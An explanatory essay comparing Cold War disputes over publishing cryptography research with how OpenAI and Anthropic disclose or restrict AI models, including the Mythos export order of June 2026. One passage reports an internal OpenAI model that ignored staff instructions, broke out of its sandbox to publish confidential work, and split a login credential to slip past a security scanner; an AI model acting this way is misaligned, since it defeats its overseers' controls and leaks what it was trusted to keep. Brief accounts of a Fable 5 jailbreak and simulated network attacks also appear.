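In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, warning that papers at a coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA, but he signed as an IEEE member and gave only his home address. Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant to the National Academies, recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that the IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers to ensure their universities' legal backing. The government took no action, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. It also found that the vagueness of the rules was bad for scholarly work, which may explain why a private letter caused so much alarm.

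The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the NSA a stronger power over patent applications. If the head of a defence agency thinks that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the Patent Office forbade Davida to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave him no reason, time limit or way to appeal.

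After protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called it a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. But he had personally approved another order that year, on a voice scrambler from Seattle, after his reviewers disagreed about it. In cases of doubt, he said, "we should err on the side of national security". Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the scrambler order lasted until October, when the NSA decided that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived".

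Most secrecy orders never got this kind of publicity. The House Committee on Government Operations counted between 4,100 and 5,100 in force at any time over about 20 years, nearly all of them for the armed services. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. By 1980 the NSA had cut its list to seven orders, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

The agency also tried to influence research grants. In April 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The House committee found no law, policy or regulation to support this claim.

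In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund that work instead. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money because he feared the agency might classify his results, and he spoke of "a very frightening collusion between agencies". The NSF approved his grant in December, on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

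### Inman's case for restraint

In 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. In a speech the next January, he said that others worried about the government having too much power over private cryptology, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). He argued that if academics published ways of breaking codes, foreign governments would learn that their own codes were weak and replace them, and the NSA would lose intelligence. Academics might also independently discover and publish principles on which American codes relied.

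Such damage could last a long time. Wallerstein notes that the NSA was then working on equipment meant to stay in use until 2030, and that some machines from shortly after the Second World War were still in service.

Inman proposed letting private research continue and restricting only a central core of critical information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court, and compensation for anyone who lost money. Davida replied that theory and application are often almost the same in computer science, since anyone with a microprocessor can quickly turn a published procedure into a working cipher machine. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, thought policing ideas was impossible and would do the country more harm than good. Businesses also needed strong ciphers to protect themselves against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could weaken national security.

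The argument was hard to settle because the best evidence for Inman's side was secret. At a hearing in March 1980, he told the House subcommittee that, in documented cases, publication had caused the country to lose vital information. The intelligence committee had seen these cases, but he could not describe them to Davida, Kahn or the members questioning him. He also said that the government had already examined every idea to come out of public research so far. His staff worried about how far the same researchers might get in ten years.

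Inman, by then a retired admiral, told Stanford's alumni magazine that he thought he should have been less concerned (cited in Sean, 2015, *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*).

In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required permission to disclose privately developed cryptographic ideas, but that a precise rule requiring review before publication might be acceptable if it had proper safeguards. Inman disputed this opinion. The government did not release it, and it became public only because the House subcommittee printed it.

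### Review before publication

Inman's call for a dialogue led the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, to convene the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. None of the outside members had a security clearance for the work, so they agreed to accept without proof, at least provisionally, that publication could endanger national security. By mid-September they still had not received the Justice Department's opinion, although the NSA had known about it for two years.

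The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any proposed cuts or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to submit a paper or accept the changes.

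Only Davida dissented. He thought basic research was too difficult to separate from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It objected to only two, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the outcome. This is some evidence that the burden on researchers was light, though the figures leave out those who sent nothing or avoided the subject. Because journals reviewed papers at the same time as the agency, the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough would slip through.

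Davida had feared that the review would become compulsory, but Congress never made it mandatory. According to Technology's Stories, the dispute over academic research seemed settled within a few years, in favour of free speech. Wallerstein thought cryptography had been an unusually easy case because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA was competent to judge the papers. Other sciences did not meet these conditions. It is an open question whether the voluntary review of AI models that the US government introduced in 2026 meets them.

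### The British discovery

The most important result of the period was public-key cryptography. With an ordinary cipher such as DES, the sender and the receiver must share a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of using two related keys. It is like a mailbox with two combinations. The owner gives one to anyone who wants to put a message in and keeps the other for taking messages out. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical cipher of this kind. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* calls these ideas the foundation of most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet.

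British researchers had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, described the possibility of "non-secret encryption" in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a variant of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson added reports in 1974 and 1976, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that Ellis died a few days before the agency released his account. The claim was GCHQ's own, but the agency published internal papers to support it, and Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

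British secrecy kept the idea of public-key cryptography from the public for about six years and the RSA method for about four. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for longer, from 1974 at the latest until around 1990. In both cases, university researchers made the discovery independently, without a leak. For 21 years after the Americans published the public-key idea, GCHQ's secrecy mainly hid the fact that Ellis, Cocks and Williamson had made the discoveries first.

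## OpenAI: what it has told other scientists since 2019

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders encouraged staff to publish their papers and code. By 2018 it was more cautious, and wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Unlike IBM's cipher designers, who kept quiet after talks with the NSA, OpenAI mostly decided for itself what to tell other scientists, and its decisions varied from model to model.

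### Four models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) described the model's design and gave its size as 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained the model on about 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had rated well. Other scientists got this description and the smallest of four versions of the model, but not the data or the training code.

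OpenAI then released the larger versions one by one over nine months, in what it called a staged release, while outside partners studied risks such as whether readers believed the model's text and how well the model imitated extremist propaganda. When the full model came out in November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay gave people a few months to prepare, but nobody can tell whether it prevented any harm.

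With GPT-3, OpenAI published more numbers but no weights. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave its size as 175 billion parameters and listed how much text came from each source, though they identified two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". These figures let outsiders check the computing power. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations in training at

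C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass through the model and four more to adjust it. For 300 billion tokens the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, and the paper's own figure was 3.14 × 10^23. A reader could go on to estimate the cost and judge who else could afford such a model.

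OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it. The company explained that sales would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off customers who misused the model.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to about 100 pages of test results and safety findings but omits the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it and the make-up of its training data. One chart shows that OpenAI had predicted the model's final error from much smaller training runs. The chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out the real amount. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

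| | GPT-2, 2019 (history) | GPT-3, 2020 (history) | GPT-4, 2023 (history) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Withheld | No figure in the EU data summary |
| Architecture | Described | Described in detail | General type only | Data summary mentions only text output and the kinds of input |
| Data | Selection method; data withheld | Amount from each source; two sources unidentified | "Public" and "licensed", no details | Size ranges and types; one dataset named |
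| Compute | Not in the paper | 3.14 × 10^23 operations | Withheld | More than 100,000 chips |
| Weights | Released in stages over nine months | Withheld; paid access | Withheld; paid access | Withheld; selected customers first, then paid access |
| Safety tests | Studies of misuse with outside partners | Tests for bias, discussion of misuse | System card | System card, amended after six days |
| Reason for withholding | Malicious use | Income, cost of running it, control of misuse | Competition and safety | None in the EU data summary |

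OpenAI published more about Astra's training data than about GPT-4's because the European Union's AI Act requires a summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It also discloses that OpenAI used text generated by three earlier GPT models and may have trained Astra on people's conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticked the highest of three boxes, "More than 10 trillion tokens". The form has no field for parameters or computing power. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but readers can't calculate the total computation from that without knowing how long the chips ran.

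OpenAI now publishes far more about its safety tests than it did in 2019. Six days after issuing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and conceded that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. These are the company's own tests, and results can depend heavily on how a tester sets them up. OpenAI reported a score of 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, confirmed a score of this size using memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, but Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup the foundation uses to compare companies.

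Companies can disclose more than this. OpenAI itself did so in August 2025, when it published the weights and sizes of two smaller models, called gpt-oss. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The researchers had revised many of the indicators, so harder questions may account for part of the fall. The index measures only disclosure, so a company that disclosed a reckless training method would still earn points for doing so.

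### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

A developer can also influence the tests that outsiders use. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems private so that models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI's funding of the supposedly independent test became public only after the record score.

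Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six major contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's special access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part had they known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and its access to most of the problems and solutions until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but had not named it. Besiroglu conceded that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

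Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 to test for memorisation. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the answers. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's own test had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and a somewhat different set of problems.

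Keeping the questions secret also made their errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch issued a new edition that corrected mistakes in 42% of the problems. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 98% on the hardest part of the benchmark.

### The long-running model of July 2026

The two versions of o3 were an early example of a gap between internal and public models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes another. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could earn gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and did not plan to release it for months.

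In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. On 20 July it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports that the same model, designed to work alone for very long periods, misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the usual tests had not caught.

In one trial the model worked on a public contest for training a small language model quickly. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted an improved training method that OpenAI had meant to keep inside the company. OpenAI quickly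 closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it, including a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login credential, the model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise and rejoined them later.

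OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged those they missed to be minor. Internal use had resumed several weeks before the public read about the pause.

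The examples are detailed enough for other laboratories to look for the same behaviour. But OpenAI did not give the date of the pause, the number of incidents or the monitor's error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how common the failures were or how well the repair worked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. Later that month it announced that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 other open problems, but did not say which. Mathematicians complained that they could not check claims without proofs. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation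 in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

Anyone can read these proofs, and a computer can check the ones OpenAI translated into Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader does not have to trust OpenAI or see the model that wrote it. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

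A person still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one claimed in the paper. If the Lean version includes an assumption that nothing can satisfy, the computer will accept any conclusion. The Navier–Stokes solution had a milder mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof, as reported in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs.

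More than half of the main results have no Lean version, so human readers have to check them. Experts found a significant mistake almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others relied on it. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Open publication worked well here, but probably few people have read most of the collection closely, so the number of errors found early is weak evidence of how many remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to have errors that may be serious.

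Outsiders cannot check how the model produced the results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it published neither the prompts nor the computing power used for each problem, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes. OpenAI's own advisers, a panel of mathematicians that it had helped to set up at the Institute for Advanced Study, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

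The selection is also hard to judge. The model's success rate can't be found by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives about 9%, because a family can contain several results. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which by the company's account number in the thousands. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model is weak in whole areas of mathematics. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

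In February, OpenAI had taken part in a more informative test called First Proof, for which outside mathematicians chose ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains an internal model's attempts at all ten. At least five were probably correct, while experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. When the company announced ten results from a version of Astra that summer, Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many problems it had tried without success. In October it at least gave the total.

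It is also unclear how much the models' results owe to other people's work. Scientific American found that a key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI seemed to overlook in its first announcement. In a more bitter dispute over Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Readers cannot settle the matter from the proof, because the evidence would be in the company's training data and internal records.

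### Safety, competition and the critics

The July account is good evidence for OpenAI's safety argument. Staff found the model's failures while only a limited group could use it, and public release would have given far more people a system that could get around its restrictions. Delaney and Acharya, who want more government oversight of internal models, agree that private testing before release is good. They also take theft seriously. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained details of how its researchers designed models.

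But they also point to a commercial motive. A company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell it to rivals, and the more it speeds up the work, the less reason the company has. Critics of the GPT-4 report argued that secrecy about data was itself bad for safety. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected that people cannot decide where a model is unsuitable without knowing what biases its training data contains.

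Safety is a weaker reason for withholding the list of unsolved mathematics problems, because it is hard to see how an attacker could use the list. Prompts and computing costs might help a competitor, but other scientists also need them to judge whether a result came from a better model or from more attempts.

OpenAI has also been criticised for publishing too much at once, and on 26 October it tried another method. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that OpenAI had given three new results to outside experts, whom it called "shepherds". According to *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, OpenAI will claim no academic credit, and the physicists among the shepherds may decide when to publish. Two of the results are public. The third is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee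 of five physicists is keeping the proof private until they are convinced it is correct, which spares other scientists another wave of unchecked work but leaves the checking to the committee.

In a podcast interview quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". He replied "We do. Of course." when asked whether OpenAI had more unpublished breakthroughs.

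## Claude Mythos: selected access and the export order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company withheld it from general release and let about 50 organisations use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June it put a version with strong safeguards on general sale. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

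### Who learned of Mythos, and when

The first outsiders to use Mythos were customers whom Anthropic had invited to test it, and the public learned of the model by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement that described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The software behind the company's website made uploaded files public by default. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store to searches and confirmed that it was testing the model. Attackers and rivals could learn from the leak that such a capability existed, but they did not get the model itself.

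Senior US officials knew about Mythos by the end of March, if a second-hand account is right. According to the small news site Claw Times (2026), Axios reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks "much more likely" that year. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed "ongoing discussions" with US officials but did not say when they had begun.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after its programme for giving defenders the model before attackers have anything similar. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the bank JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws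 unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that the makers had repaired. For many of the others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a text. Nobody can practically recover the text from the string, but anyone who later receives the text can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. Anthropic could therefore prove afterwards what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime. Szilard's friends proposed a similar arrangement in 1939, in which journals would record a paper's date and print the paper later.

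On the same Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to OODA Loop. JPMorgan's chief could not attend, but his was the only bank Anthropic had named as a launch partner. Officials also reportedly encouraged several of the banks to test the model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted by Dataconomy, described the company's position as "the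 government has to know about this stuff".

Among foreign governments, Britain was best placed to assess Mythos Preview. Its testing institute, AISI, had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so it could check Anthropic's claims itself. Governments without such access mostly had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI chose to publish.

### AISI's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It had run the same kinds of test on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

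A real attack requires many such successes in a row. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps across all 10 attempts, so the seven incomplete ones must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

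A long chain is a demanding test because small chances of failure at each step compound. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, with a chance *p* of success at each, the chance of finishing would be *p*^32, and a model would need *p* ≈ 0.96 to finish three times in ten. This is only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is also wide, from about 7% to 65%.

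From this result, AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos failed on a second simulation, called "Cooling Tower".

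Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could be luck. The second simulation had not been completed before, so those results are better evidence of improvement.

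These reports gave people who could not use the model an assessment of it from AISI, which did not sell it. Officials and companies could use them to judge how urgently to repair their systems, and the reports contained nothing that would help someone carry out an attack. But AISI could produce them only because Anthropic had given it access to the model.

The reports did not end the argument over whether Anthropic was exaggerating. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not caused a catastrophe, as Epoch AI noted in a review of the public evidence. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 might have effective safeguards and defenders had already spent some time repairing flaws.

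### Those without access

The first group of partners included a high proportion of technology companies. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been underrepresented. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools of this kind, so even the larger programme reached a very small share of them. Those outside it still benefited when a partner repaired software that they used. By the time of the expansion, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but checking and repairing them had become slower than finding them.

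*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, sets out the objections of those excluded from selected access. It accepts that there are good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public, but raises the questions of who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone refused access can do about it. Some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received or how freely they could test a model. Independent evaluators need more access as models become more capable, but there is no agreement on how much is enough. Foreign governments and companies also worry that their access depends on American politics.

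Restricting access also has a practical weakness, because a restricted group can still contain many people. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorized group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The restriction still kept the model from most potential attackers, and the intruders had apparently used the model without obtaining its weights.

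Anthropic's choice of foreign partners also brought it into conflict with the White House. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without any such threat.

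### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon sold Anthropic's models through its cloud business and was a Glasswing partner. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request.

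Several calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). American citizens could still legally use the models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality as each request came in, so it switched both models off for all customers.

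The two sides disagree about what happened that day. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had been given 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Another source told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts may be partly true. Amodei argued in the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and an official who wanted an immediate fix could easily have heard that as a refusal.

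Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order. It argued that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic also distinguished between a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do a few specific things, and a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic thought that if a narrow one were reason enough to recall a model, no company could release new models.

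More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter on 14 June. The company's later tests also supported its case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, though every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company had not mentioned this code on 12 June. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

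This evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The government published neither Amazon's report nor an assessment of its own. It may also have had other reasons for the order. According to Nolan, Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Admiral Inman's critics were in a similar position in 1980, when the NSA's best evidence for restricting cryptography was too secret to show them.

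The dispute was also hard to settle because the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The June jailbreak would score low on the first two, judging by Anthropic's evidence. Officials and companies could still disagree about the scores under such a scale, but they would be using the same criteria.

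### How using a model became an export

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses such letters to notify a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for something. It does not have to publish a rule first. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

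Lutnick claimed two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who believed the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

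On these grounds, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models out of the United States, moving them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a foreign country, or releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic had to apply through an online portal, and the licence requirement would last until BIS issued another letter. Violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives these terms.

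The second ground fits the order badly because it concerns military intelligence services in named countries, while the order applied worldwide and covered civilian users such as a hospital in Britain. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), thought that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing military misuse, but that a worldwide requirement on this ground had no precedent. Lutnick also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

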